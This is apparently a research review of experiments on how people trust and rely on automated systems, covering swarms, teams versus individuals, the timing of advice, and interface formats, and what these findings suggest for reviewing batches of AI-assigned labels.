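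Capiola and colleagues interpret their results as support for system-wide trust, but swarm studies are a weaker test of it than gauge studies. Participants rated the swarm as a whole, so their ratings can't show whether they lost trust in the robots that still worked. Losing half the robots is also a sensible reason to be cautious about the next mission, even if the current one went well. And because robots in a swarm follow their neighbours, a faulty robot can misdirect working ones, whereas a faulty gauge cannot affect the gauge beside it.

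Repairing the fault may not fully restore trust. In *Trust Repair in Human-Swarm Teams*, Liu, Cai and colleagues tested a method that corrects the behaviour of faulty swarms. People trusted the repaired swarms more than faulty ones but less than normal ones.

### Judging a swarm by its looks

In a 2017 study of target searches, Changjoo Nam and colleagues found that trust ratings during the search followed the swarm's appearance (how well the robots' directions matched and how widely they spread out) more closely than its results. This could explain any cases where people trust a swarm less when it is performing well.

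In a follow-up study, *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, Nam, Li and colleagues had 20 people supervise 32 simulated robots looking for 100 hidden targets. Participants steered the swarm themselves, let a search algorithm steer it, or shared control with the algorithm. They reported their trust on a slider from −10 to +10 at least every 30 seconds.

| Who steered | Average trust | Targets found | Correlation between trust and current performance |
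|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 5.1 | 74 | −0.08 |
| Shared | 4.0 | 66 | −0.01 |
| Algorithm | 2.6 | 56 | 0.14 |

Within each of the three arrangements, trust barely followed performance from moment to moment, but the arrangements with higher average performance also had higher average trust. Nam and colleagues attribute the low trust in the algorithm mainly to participants' lack of control. They may be right, but the algorithm also found fewer targets, so we can't tell from the averages whether trust was low because of the lack of control or the worse performance.

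The link was slightly stronger when participants only watched, perhaps because steering left them less attention for the results. The screen showed the number of targets found, but participants had no way to tell whether 40 targets after three minutes was good or bad. By contrast, they could see the swarm's shape all the time.

Nam and colleagues also compared moments when participants corrected the swarm with moments when they did not. When participants steered on their own, they made corrections when the robots' directions matched less well and the swarm was more compact. Under shared control, they made corrections when the directions matched better and the swarm was more spread out. These results are less reliable than they look, because the analysis treated more than a million measurements from 20 people, taken 60 times a second, almost as if they were independent. This makes even tiny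 differences statistically significant. When participants steered on their own, for example, the swarm covered an average of 2,160 square metres during corrections and 2,229 otherwise, a difference of 3%.

Nam, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms*, reached the same general conclusion, that people base their trust in a swarm on its physical characteristics because they can't clearly see how well it is performing. The models they built from this analysis predicted people's trust with up to 40% less error than an existing model.

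Trust in a swarm appears to follow its reliability when that reliability is easier to see. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), in *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, had 32 people supervise a swarm of drones that recommended whether to collect each possible target. People relied more on a more reliable swarm, and changes in their trust partly accounted for this. They accepted more of its right recommendations but also rejected fewer of its wrong ones. The participants supervised many drones but judged the swarm one recommendation at a time, much like an employee labelling single messages.

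### From sets of machines to batches of labels

None of these experiments varied whether people judged the machines one at a time or as a group. Everyone in the gauge studies saw all the gauges at once. The studies can show that a fault spreads distrust within a set, but not that people would have trusted the reliable machines more if they had seen them separately.

A set of machines also differs from a batch of decisions. Four gauges can differ in reliability, so judging them as a group is often a mistake. The ten labels in a batch all come from one program, and each is evidence about that program, so an employee who finds a wrong label has good reason to check the other nine more carefully.

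The nine correct labels are evidence too. Suppose an employee thinks it equally likely that the program is 95% or 70% accurate. If the first label they read is wrong, the probability that the program is the 95% accurate one falls from 50% to 14%. If they read on and find that the other nine are right, it rises to 72%. A batch of ten with one error should therefore leave this employee more confident in the program than before. Someone who stops reading at the error, or remembers only that the batch was flawed, would become less confident.

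Component-specific trust also matters when a program is better at some topics than others. A program that labels 95% of billing messages and 70% of delivery messages correctly is 82.5% accurate overall if it handles equal numbers of both. An employee who trusts it equally on both topics will check too many billing labels and too few delivery labels. Batching might help, because it sorts the messages by topic and lets the employee see the program's record on each. An experimenter could test this by asking people to rate their trust in the program on each topic after labelling either single messages or batches.

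The swarm studies resemble batching more closely in that a single command covers many units. They also make it more plausible that people judge a batch by how orderly it looks, so a batch that is correct but looks disorderly could lower trust. But an employee can read ten short messages and check each label, while a swarm's supervisor can't check 256 robots that way. Appearance should matter most for employees who are hurried or whose batches contain long documents.

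*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how often AI agents checked their teammates' work. After a failure, some models checked only the teammate that had failed, while others became more cautious towards the whole team. Failures that came close together reduced trust for longer than the same number spread out. If people react the same way, putting all of a program's errors into one batch would protect trust less than the small number of flawed batches suggests.

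## Do groups of people trust an automated system differently from individuals?

Deciding "in groups" can also mean that several people decide one case together, as a jury does. Findings about such teams cannot substitute for findings about batches of cases, but they are still useful for understanding trust because they show how much people's reliance on a system can change without any clear change in their opinion of it.

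### Talking it over makes trust more extreme

According to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization*, like-minded people who discuss something tend to end up with a stronger version of the view they started with, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. Discussion tends to make a cautious group more cautious and a risk-inclined group more willing to take risks. Two colleagues who each rate the help-desk program 5 out of 7 might settle on a joint rating of 6, while two who each rate it 3 might settle on 2.

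Xu and Montague (2013), in *Group polarization of trust in technology*, tested whether discussing a technology in a group makes people's trust in it more extreme. They had 24 people work in pairs on several computer tasks at once, and varied the difficulty of the tasks and the reliability of the technology. Participants first rated their trust individually, then discussed it with their partner and gave a joint rating. The joint ratings were more extreme than the average of the two members' own ratings. When the technology was reliable, trust was higher after the discussion.

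Polarisation can help or harm calibration. In the invented example, discussion widens the gap in trust between a good and a poor program from 2 points to 4, so people distinguish the two more sharply. But if the right rating for the good program was 5, the 6 it gets after discussion is too high. And if both colleagues formed a good impression of a poor program because of lucky results on the first morning, talking about it would strengthen their mistake.

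Twelve pairs are a small sample, and a joint rating does not show what either member privately thinks. A member who would have given a rating of 5 alone may agree to 6 to end the conversation. Asking both members for a private rating afterwards would show whether their trust had changed.

*Active and Passive User Trust in Sociotechnical Systems* (Montague, Lee and Xu, 2015) describes the larger project that the experiment was part of. Each pair shared one computer. One member had the keyboard and joystick, and the other could only watch and talk. The pair responded to lights and dials, kept a moving target in the centre of the screen, and controlled pumps to keep two tanks at the right level. In the unreliable version, some pumps did not respond, so the pair could not keep one tank at the right level.

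In one of the project's experiments, members of 27 pairs separately rated their trust after each six-minute trial. They trusted the faulty pumps less than the normal ones, so trust followed reliability, at least in relative terms. Trust did not detectably differ between the member at the controls and the one watching, but the two may have formed it in different ways. Montague and colleagues say an earlier study found that the watcher's trust depended mainly on communication with the person at the controls. *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience* reports that people riding together in a Tesla also formed trust partly by making sense of the car's behaviour as a group.

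### Predicting reoffending, alone or in a team

None of those pairs were compared with people working alone. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison. The researchers recruited 326 people on Mechanical Turk to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, participants saw a short profile, including age, criminal record and current charge, along with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that many US states have used for this purpose.

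Everyone started with eight practice cases and learned the outcome of each. COMPAS was right on five of the eight, or 62.5%, and the average participant was right on 63.1%. Then 93 people judged six more cases alone, while the others formed 92 teams and discussed the cases in an online chat until they agreed. The researchers aimed for teams of three, but some members dropped out, which left 49 trios and 43 pairs. Nobody learned the outcomes of these six cases while working on them. The researchers drew the cases from a set of 30 profiles, and COMPAS was right on only 56.7% of that set.

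| | Individuals | Teams | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm | 60% | 73% | 0.5 |
| Followed it when it was wrong (overreliance) | 53% | 68% | 0.4 |
| Rejected it when it was right (underreliance) | 37% | 24% | 0.4 |
| Final accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% | 0.1 (not significant) |

Teams followed the algorithm more often than individuals did, whether or not it was right, and were no better at telling its correct predictions from its incorrect ones. They followed 76% of the correct predictions and 68% of the incorrect ones, a gap of 8 points, compared with 10 points for individuals.

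The extra reliance hardly changed accuracy because the algorithm was only slightly better than chance. If the algorithm had been right 90% of the time, and people had still followed its right and wrong predictions at the same rates, teams would have been right on about 72% of cases and individuals on about 61%.

Teams were more confident than individuals when they rightly overrode the algorithm. Their members rated their confidence in these decisions at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation that is only just significant (p = 0.047). Individuals were generally much less confident when they went against the algorithm than when they agreed with it, and teams showed no similar drop. Chiang and colleagues suggest that teams override the algorithm mainly when one member feels strongly that it is wrong. In one team's chat, a member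 objected that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the others quickly agreed.

The researchers also argue that teams did not follow the algorithm blindly. The algorithm wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones, yet teams were about equally accurate for both (56.9% and 58.7%), while individuals were 14 points less accurate for Black defendants. This is some evidence that teams used their own judgement, but the gap of 8 points against 10 doesn't show that they were better at spotting the algorithm's errors in general.

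### The algorithm as tiebreaker

Chiang and colleagues measured reliance on the algorithm but did not ask people how much they trusted it. Reliance could rise without any rise in trust if teams use the algorithm to settle disagreements, as the chat logs show some did. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

A simple calculation shows how much a group's decision rule could matter. Suppose each team member would follow the algorithm 60% of the time, as the individuals did, and that members decide independently. A pair that uses the algorithm as a tiebreaker rejects it only if both members want to, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so the pair follows it 84% of the time. A trio that decides by majority follows it 65% of the time. With 43 pairs and 49 trios, the average is 74%, close to the 73% in the experiment.

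By the same calculation, teams would follow 77% of the algorithm's right predictions and 65% of its wrong ones. They actually followed 76% and 68%. This shows that teams could follow an algorithm much more than individuals do even if no member trusted it more. It doesn't prove that teams decided this way. People who read the same profile often reach the same opinion, so real teams have fewer ties than the calculation assumes. Comparing the pairs with the trios would be a good test, because the calculation predicts a 19-point difference between them.

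One exploratory result from Chiang and colleagues suggests that teams don't use the algorithm as a tiebreaker. The researchers classed 13 teams as diverse because their members had very different ideas about how a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge affect the risk of reoffending. These teams presumably disagreed more often and so should have needed a tiebreaker more, but they followed the algorithm 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79 teams. Thirteen teams are too few to settle the matter, and the researchers warn against reading much into this analysis.

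Other explanations are possible. Many teams began with the algorithm's prediction, which may have anchored the rest of the discussion, and some members kept reminding the others of it. Team members also gave the algorithm slightly more credit for right decisions than individuals did (96% of an equal share, compared with 89%), which is the closest the study comes to measuring an attitude.

### Logic puzzles in teams of four

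Natali, Marconi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*. They gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated chatbot that offered an answer and an explanation for each. They had the chatbot get the first nine right, to make a good impression, and six of the last ten wrong, so it was right on 13 of the 19 (68%).

Twenty-two students worked alone and the rest worked in teams of four. Everyone first answered each puzzle individually. Students working alone then saw the chatbot's answer and made a final choice. Some teams saw the chatbot's answer before discussing the puzzle, while others discussed it for a minute and agreed on an answer before consulting the chatbot.

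| | Before discussion and advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that saw the advice first | 58% | 79% |
| Teams that discussed first | 50% | 75% |
| Students working alone | not reported | 69% |

The "before" figures for teams combine the members' individual answers, weighted by confidence. In the end, teams did better than both the chatbot and the students working alone, but their lead over the chatbot was not statistically significant.

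Teams also showed significantly less automation bias, which Natali and colleagues define as abandoning a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one. They conclude that people rely on AI less when they work in teams. But teams and individuals did not detectably differ in the opposite error, which is sticking with a wrong answer when the chatbot is right. These two results show that teams were harder to mislead, but not that they relied on the chatbot less overall.

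Both team members and students working alone reported more trust in AI after the session, even though the chatbot had been wrong on most of the last ten puzzles. Team members' trust was significantly higher after the session (p = 0.028, effect size 0.31), but it is unclear from the paper whether this compares them with students working alone or with their own earlier ratings. Trust can rise even when automation bias is low. If teammates catch the chatbot's errors, the team does well, and its members may think better of a tool that was part of the success.

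The results come from very few teams. The paper mentions six, but its statistical tests use 57 decisions from teams that saw the advice first and 76 from teams that discussed first, which makes seven teams at 19 puzzles each. These teams received 42 wrong suggestions in all. If they started with the right answer on about half of those puzzles, they had only about 20 chances to be misled. The accuracy tests also treat every puzzle as a separate observation, although each team solved 19 of them, so they probably understate the uncertainty.

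The paper also describes deliberation with peers as the most powerful boost to performance, but its figures only partly support this. In the teams that discussed first, combining the members' individual answers gave 38 errors. Discussion cut this to 32, and the chatbot's advice plus another minute to talk cut it to 19.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the conflict could come from how the researchers counted. Chiang and colleagues counted every wrong prediction that people went along with, including those where they would have made the same mistake alone. Natali and colleagues counted only right answers that people gave up. Here is an invented example with ten wrong suggestions on yes-or-no questions:

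| | Individual | Team |
|---|---|---|
| First answer already matched the wrong suggestion | 5 | 7 |
| First answer was right, then switched | 2 | 1 |
| First answer was right and stayed right | 3 | 2 |
| Overreliance as Chiang and colleagues count it | 7 of 10 (70%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Automation bias, as a share of right first answers | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |

The team looks more reliant by one measure and less reliant by the other. This can't be the whole explanation, because Chiang's teams also rejected fewer correct predictions than individuals did, and Natali's teams showed no clear difference from individuals in how often they rejected correct predictions.

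The tasks also differ in whether anyone can prove an answer. A student who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why the solution works, which gives them a reason to reject a wrong suggestion from the chatbot. Nobody can prove in a chat that a defendant will reoffend. When Chiang and colleagues tested people without the algorithm on the profiles used in the main task, the participants averaged 47.5% accuracy, so most group members had little basis for disputing the algorithm's prediction.

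If four team members each have an independent 50% chance of solving a puzzle, at least one of them will solve it 94% of the time. Real teams do much worse. Natali's teams that discussed first got only 58% of puzzles right after their minute of discussion, perhaps because everyone failed on the same puzzles, or because the member with the right answer had too little time to persuade the others.

Another likely reason is that Natali's students committed to an answer before they saw the chatbot's, whereas Chiang's participants saw the algorithm's prediction from the start. Natali's teams of four therefore had their own answers to discuss as well as the chatbot's. They also met in person, while Chiang's groups were two or three anonymous strangers who typed to each other. With so many differences between the studies, nobody can say which mattered most.

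Quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* behaved more like Natali's students. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct advice and gave up a right answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time. But when several AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned right answers more than 10% of the time, so their overreliance depended heavily on how the advice appeared to them. The reported results include no comparison with people playing alone.

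### Pairs planning a trip

Task difficulty can also change how much teams follow an AI whose accuracy stays the same. In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) had 256 people work in pairs to find the best of ten travel routes, balancing time against cost. Each pair planned three trips, and the AI recommended the right route for two of them. Members first chose a route on their own and discussed it in a chat, then saw the AI's advice and agreed on a final choice.

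The researchers varied the task in two ways. Pairs had to consider either four factors, such as travel time and fare, or eight. They received either exact information or, for things like traffic and weather, only ranges and probabilities.

| | Final accuracy | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Four factors | 79% | 56% |
| Eight factors | 62% | 51% |
| Exact information | 91% | 65% |
| Uncertain information | 51% | 43% |

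The number of factors had no significant effect on how often pairs agreed with the AI, but uncertainty lowered agreement sharply. With exact information, agreement was close to 67%, the rate a pair would reach by accepting all the right advice and none of the wrong. With uncertain information, pairs agreed with the AI only 43% of the time, so they must have rejected at least about a third of the right advice. Following the AI every time would have made them right on 67% of trips instead of 51%.

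This is underreliance when advice was most useful. The teams in the reoffending study, by contrast, relied on the algorithm when they faced an uncertain task. The number of options explains part of the difference. Two people guessing between "will reoffend" and "will not" agree with the algorithm about half the time by chance, while two people guessing among ten routes agree with the AI only a tenth of the time. An AI is also a less natural tiebreaker when it may recommend a third route that neither person chose.

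Salimzadeh and Gadiraju did not measure trust, and nobody in their experiment worked alone throughout. Accuracy rose by 3 to 7 points, depending on the task, between the members' first choices and the joint decision, but discussion and advice both came in between, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

### No study varied both accuracy and company

None of these experiments tested both individuals and teams with both a good and a poor system, so none can show whether teams calibrate their trust differently from individuals.

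| Study | Did the system's accuracy vary? | Did some people work alone and others in teams? | Did the researchers measure trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Montague | yes | no, everyone worked in pairs | yes |
| Chiang and colleagues | no | yes | no, only reliance |
| Natali and colleagues | no | yes | yes |
| Salimzadeh and Gadiraju | no | no | no |

Xu and Montague came closest to answering this question, because they had the same people rate reliable and unreliable technology both privately and jointly. Their experiment can show how discussion affects trust ratings, but not whether people who use a system together judge it differently from people who use it alone.

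None of the four studies found that working in a team lowered trust in an accurate system. The two that measured trust point towards higher trust, one after discussion of reliable technology and the other after a session of puzzles. But the systems in the puzzle study and the two that didn't measure trust were right on only 57% to 68% of cases, so those three studies could hardly have found a loss of trust in an accurate system.

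## Do other ways of arranging decisions change trust or reliance?

Someone who works alone on one case at a time can still do so in different formats. A help-desk employee might choose a topic for a message before or after seeing the program's suggestion, judge the message in one step or several, and see a detailed assessment or a single score. They might only have to flag an error, or also fix it. Researchers have tested each of these changes, mostly without batches. Their results matter for batching because a format may change what people do without changing their opinion of the system.

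### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

Many designers hope that people will follow fewer wrong suggestions if they must give their own answer first. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues tested this in *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026) with 298 people who played staff at a university's student support office. Participants read 15 student records and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out, with help from an AI that was correct for 11 of them (73%). About half saw the AI's prediction straight away. The others made their own prediction, then saw the AI's and gave a final answer. Some people in each group also saw the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction. Nobody learned during the task whether they had been right.

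People who decided first had about 58% higher odds of following the AI's wrong predictions, which would raise a rate of 50%, for example, to 61%. The abstract mentions only that there was no evidence that deciding first reduced overreliance, but the increase was statistically significant (p = 0.001). Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's prediction. Everyone saw the same four wrong predictions, so the result may depend on the four students those predictions were about.

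Among people who saw no explanations, overreliance was higher for those who decided first, but trust was not (an average of 3.20 out of 5, against 3.25 for the rest). Among people who saw explanations, trust was higher for those who decided first (3.34 against 3.09). Overall, the difference in trust was 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 0.14 in either direction, so any effect was probably smaller than a quarter of a point.

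Earlier experiments had been more encouraging. According to Spillner and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that having people decide before seeing the AI's advice reduced overreliance more than explanations did, and lowered trust. In another study, veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they had to decide first.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of delaying advice. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. The figures only partly support the researchers' conclusion that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but makes people reject more correct advice.

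In the first of three experiments, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half. They asked for it on only 27% of those pairs. When advice was optional, they did slightly worse on pairs where the AI was right, which indicates underreliance, and not clearly better on pairs where it was wrong. People followed advice more when they had asked for it, but they probably asked when they were unsure, so that comparison is weak evidence of the format's effect.

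In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer but could ask for a score of how similar the faces were. They asked for the score only 13% of the time. When they asked, they agreed with the AI less often, presumably because they already doubted it. Overall accuracy did not detectably change in either experiment.

In the last experiment, 86 people completed one set of pairs with the AI's advice on screen from the start. In another set, they decided first and saw the advice only if the AI disagreed with them. The next table shows the published figures converted into shares of the AI's right and wrong answers.

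| | Advice from the start | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, final answer wrong | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| AI wrong, final answer also wrong | 28% | 38% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

When people decided first, they rejected fewer of the AI's right answers and shared more of its wrong ones, the opposite of the paper's general conclusion. The 38% rate of shared wrong answers includes 26 points from people who had made the AI's mistake on their own and so never saw its advice. Only the other 12 points came from people who switched to a wrong answer, and overreliance did fall if only those switches are counted.

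Kokje and colleagues also report that people agreed with the advice less often when it appeared only after a disagreement. This is expected, because everyone who saw the advice had just chosen the other answer.

In both 2026 studies, the total number of final answers that matched an AI error was higher when people decided first. The face-matching result is based on only three wrong predictions per person in each format, and the small gain in overall accuracy could be due to chance. Still, neither study gives much reason to expect that answering first will protect people from a system's mistakes. Kokje and colleagues did not report a measure of trust, so their experiments provide evidence only about reliance.

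### Splitting a decision into steps

A complicated decision can be easier to check in parts. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people who judged ten factual claims using passages from Wikipedia. Each claim combined three smaller ones. One of the ten was about a poet who had won a certain prize in 1925 and received a degree from Oxford in 1930. The AI was right about seven of the ten claims.

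Everyone gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. In two of the four formats, people judged the whole claim at once. In the other two, they judged each of the claim's three parts before the whole claim, and in one of these they also rated how useful each passage was. The percentages below for right and wrong advice are averages calculated from the published results for each claim.

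| How people worked | What the AI showed | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | Its answer | 86% | 66% | 71% |
| Whole claim | Its answer and its three steps | 86% | 76% | 67% |
| Step by step | Its answer and its three steps | 80% | 66% | 66% |
| Step by step, rating every passage | Its answer and its three steps | 74% | 68% | 62% |

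Seeing the AI's steps made its wrong answers more convincing. People who worked through the steps themselves resisted wrong advice better than people who only saw them, but no better than people who saw no steps. They also rejected more of the right advice. Rating the passages was meant to make people read more carefully, but those who did it reported a significantly higher mental load and had the lowest accuracy.

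The figures for wrong advice come from only three claims, and the effect of the format varied between them. On one claim, 26% of people working step by step resisted the AI's error, compared with 9% of those who judged the whole claim and saw only the AI's answer. On another, the step-by-step group did worse, with 15% resisting the error compared with 33% of the other group.

He and colleagues also found that people who judged the individual steps more accurately did better overall. They take this as a sign that the format works for those who engage with it, but it could equally mean that some people are better at checking facts in any format.

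Reliance clearly differed between the formats. People who saw the AI's steps without working through them agreed with it 83% of the time, while the two step-by-step groups agreed 75% and 72% of the time. Answers to the questions about trust itself showed no sign of a difference (p = 0.47). Ratings of the AI's reliability and understandability came closer to a significant difference but missed the strict threshold the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses, so a small difference in those ratings remains possible.

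### One score or several

A summary saves reading, but may also discourage people from checking the details behind it. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, nearly all students, to play recruiters and pick the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard showed some participants one overall percentage for each applicant, and showed others three separate ratings, for education, abilities and personality. The researchers planted three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it had not recognised an Austrian academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

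People who saw the single score spent less time on the overview page, 106 seconds compared with 181 for the first job and 63 compared with 106 for the second. But they checked the individual pages no less and chose about as well, picking 4.2 good applicants out of five compared with 4.3 for the first job, and 4.3 compared with 4.4 for the second. They may have spent less time on the overview page only because ten numbers take less time to read than thirty.

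The abstract nevertheless recommends less aggregated data as a way to reduce automation bias and improve decisions. This advice goes beyond the results, because although people who opened more pages chose better applicants, the single score did not stop anyone from opening them. Telling participants that the system could make errors made them check somewhat more but not choose better. Reminding them of their responsibility had no detectable effect on checking or choices.

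The experiment could have missed a real effect. With about 46 people per format, it could reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.6 standard deviations or more. The task was also easy. Every group averaged more than four good choices out of five, so a better format had little room to help. Recruiters with 200 applicants and no time to open their files might rely on the score far more than the participants did.

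Breaking a recommendation into its parts can make people trust it more in practice. In Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed.

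When the assessments agreed, people who could see this followed the advice more, including when it was wrong. When the assessments conflicted, seeing the conflict made no difference, although Mishra and colleagues had expected it to prompt people to look more closely. It was reasonable for participants to rely on agreement, since it is usually a good sign and they had no way to know that it meant nothing for these cars.

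When people read an AI summary also affects how much it influences them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products from Amazon, along with an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews. Participants rated each product after every new piece of information. The summary influenced them more if they read it before the reviews than after, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

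Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even though the summary sometimes influenced their judgement more. Asking them which source they valued would therefore have given a misleading picture of what influenced them. However, the experiment can't show whether people relied on the summaries too much, because it had no right answers and didn't vary how accurate the summaries were in general.

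### Having to correct every error

An interface can also change how much work it takes to disagree. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. They all marked each figure as right or wrong, but half also had to find and type the correct value whenever they marked one as wrong. The participants who had to make corrections accepted more wrong figures than those who didn't.

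People who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. The abstract describes this as reduced engagement, but it also meant fewer mistaken rejections. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. This difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for factors such as age, attitudes and time spent, so the safest reading is that accuracy did not change.

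The extra typing seems to have made people less willing to object to the AI's answers, but no better or worse at telling which were correct. Some may also have found, while searching for the right value, that the AI had already given it.

This could happen without any change in trust, since people may accept a doubtful figure just to save work. The researchers had asked some participants about their general attitudes to AI a week earlier, but we can't tell from those answers whether the format changed anyone's trust in the system they used.

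### High trust and a wish to check

People who trust a system may still want to check its work. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 students in Milan, most of them computer scientists, to watch seven short videos and evaluate answers to questions about what happened in them. After each answer, the students rated their trust from 0 to 4. They also chose whether, if they needed a similar video summarised, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the output, or delegate the job completely. They made 392 of these choices in total.

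| Trust rating | Reject | Use and check | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 32 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 56 | 64 | 2 |
| 3 | 26 | 109 | 18 |
| 4 | 0 | 37 | 27 |

Students chose to check the output 59% of the time and to delegate fully 12% of the time. When they rated their trust at 3 or 4, they still kept control 79% of the time, mostly by checking. Even at the highest rating, they chose to check 37 out of 64 times.

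Trust still mattered a great deal. When a student's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a more hands-off option were about 15 times higher. The odds of a more hands-off choice also rose by about 22% with each video, but trust showed no such trend, so trust alone does not explain the students' choices. The students might have grown comfortable with the AI or become tired.

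The format may also have played a part. Some students saw the answer only as text, while others also saw an editable diagram of the people, objects and actions in the video. Those with the diagram were far more willing to delegate, even after the researchers accounted for trust. But the estimate is extremely imprecise, since the odds could have been anywhere from 21 to 313 times higher, and the groups were small and uneven in size. Chiatti and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

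These were also intentions about an imaginary task, and checking took no time or effort. Fewer people would check if they had forty messages left before lunch. This is one way a format could change reliance without changing trust. If many people who trust a system would like to check it, whether they do will depend on how easy the interface makes checking.

The stronger evidence for this comes from two randomised experiments, one by Spillner and colleagues and one by He and colleagues. In both, the format changed how often people followed the AI, with no detectable overall change in how much they trusted it. Reliance changed in opposite directions, as people agreed with wrong advice more often in one experiment and agreed with the AI less often overall in the other.

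### What this could mean for batch review

None of these experiments used batches, so the following suggestions are inferences that someone would still have to test.

Making the employee label every message before seeing the program's suggestions would cancel the time saved by batching, and might not reduce overreliance. Asking for a label first on only one randomly chosen message per batch would take much less time. With 1,000 messages in batches of ten, this would give 100 independent answers to compare with the program's. If the two agree about 95% of the time, 100 answers are enough to estimate the true rate of agreement to within about four percentage points. This check would be useful for monitoring but poor at catching errors, because if the program mislabels one message in a batch of ten, the check has only a 10% chance of picking it.

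A heading such as "billing" above ten messages works much like the summaries on Amazon, since the employee reads it first and it may affect how they interpret every message. Showing the messages a few seconds before the heading might reduce this effect. It would also be wise not to present ten identical labels as if they confirmed one another, because they all come from the same program and people seem to find visible agreement persuasive even when it adds no information.

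Letting employees remove stray messages with one click, and leaving the relabelling for later or for someone else, should help them catch more errors. It would probably also lead to more mistaken removals, which matter more when the program is accurate. In *Bias in the Loop*, four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong, whereas a program with 95% accuracy mislabels only 50 of 1,000 messages. If easier removal raised the share of those errors caught from 60% to 70%, and the share of correct labels removed from 2% to 4%, the employee would catch five more errors but also remove 19 more correct labels. At six seconds per message, relabelling all 24 would take about two and a half minutes, which seems worthwhile for catching five more errors. It might not be worthwhile for contracts, which take longer to read than short messages.

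Reviewing every batch step by step could tire people and make them reject good labels, as it seems to have done in the fact-checking experiment. It may be better to save step-by-step review for batches where the program is unsure or the employee has already found an error.

An interface could also offer a third button, "check later", beside "accept" and "reject". With only two buttons, an employee who thinks well of the program but wants to look more closely at a batch must either reject it to be safe, which would look like distrust, or accept it to save time, which would look like confidence. Researchers comparing batches with single decisions could include the third button in both formats and ask about trust separately.
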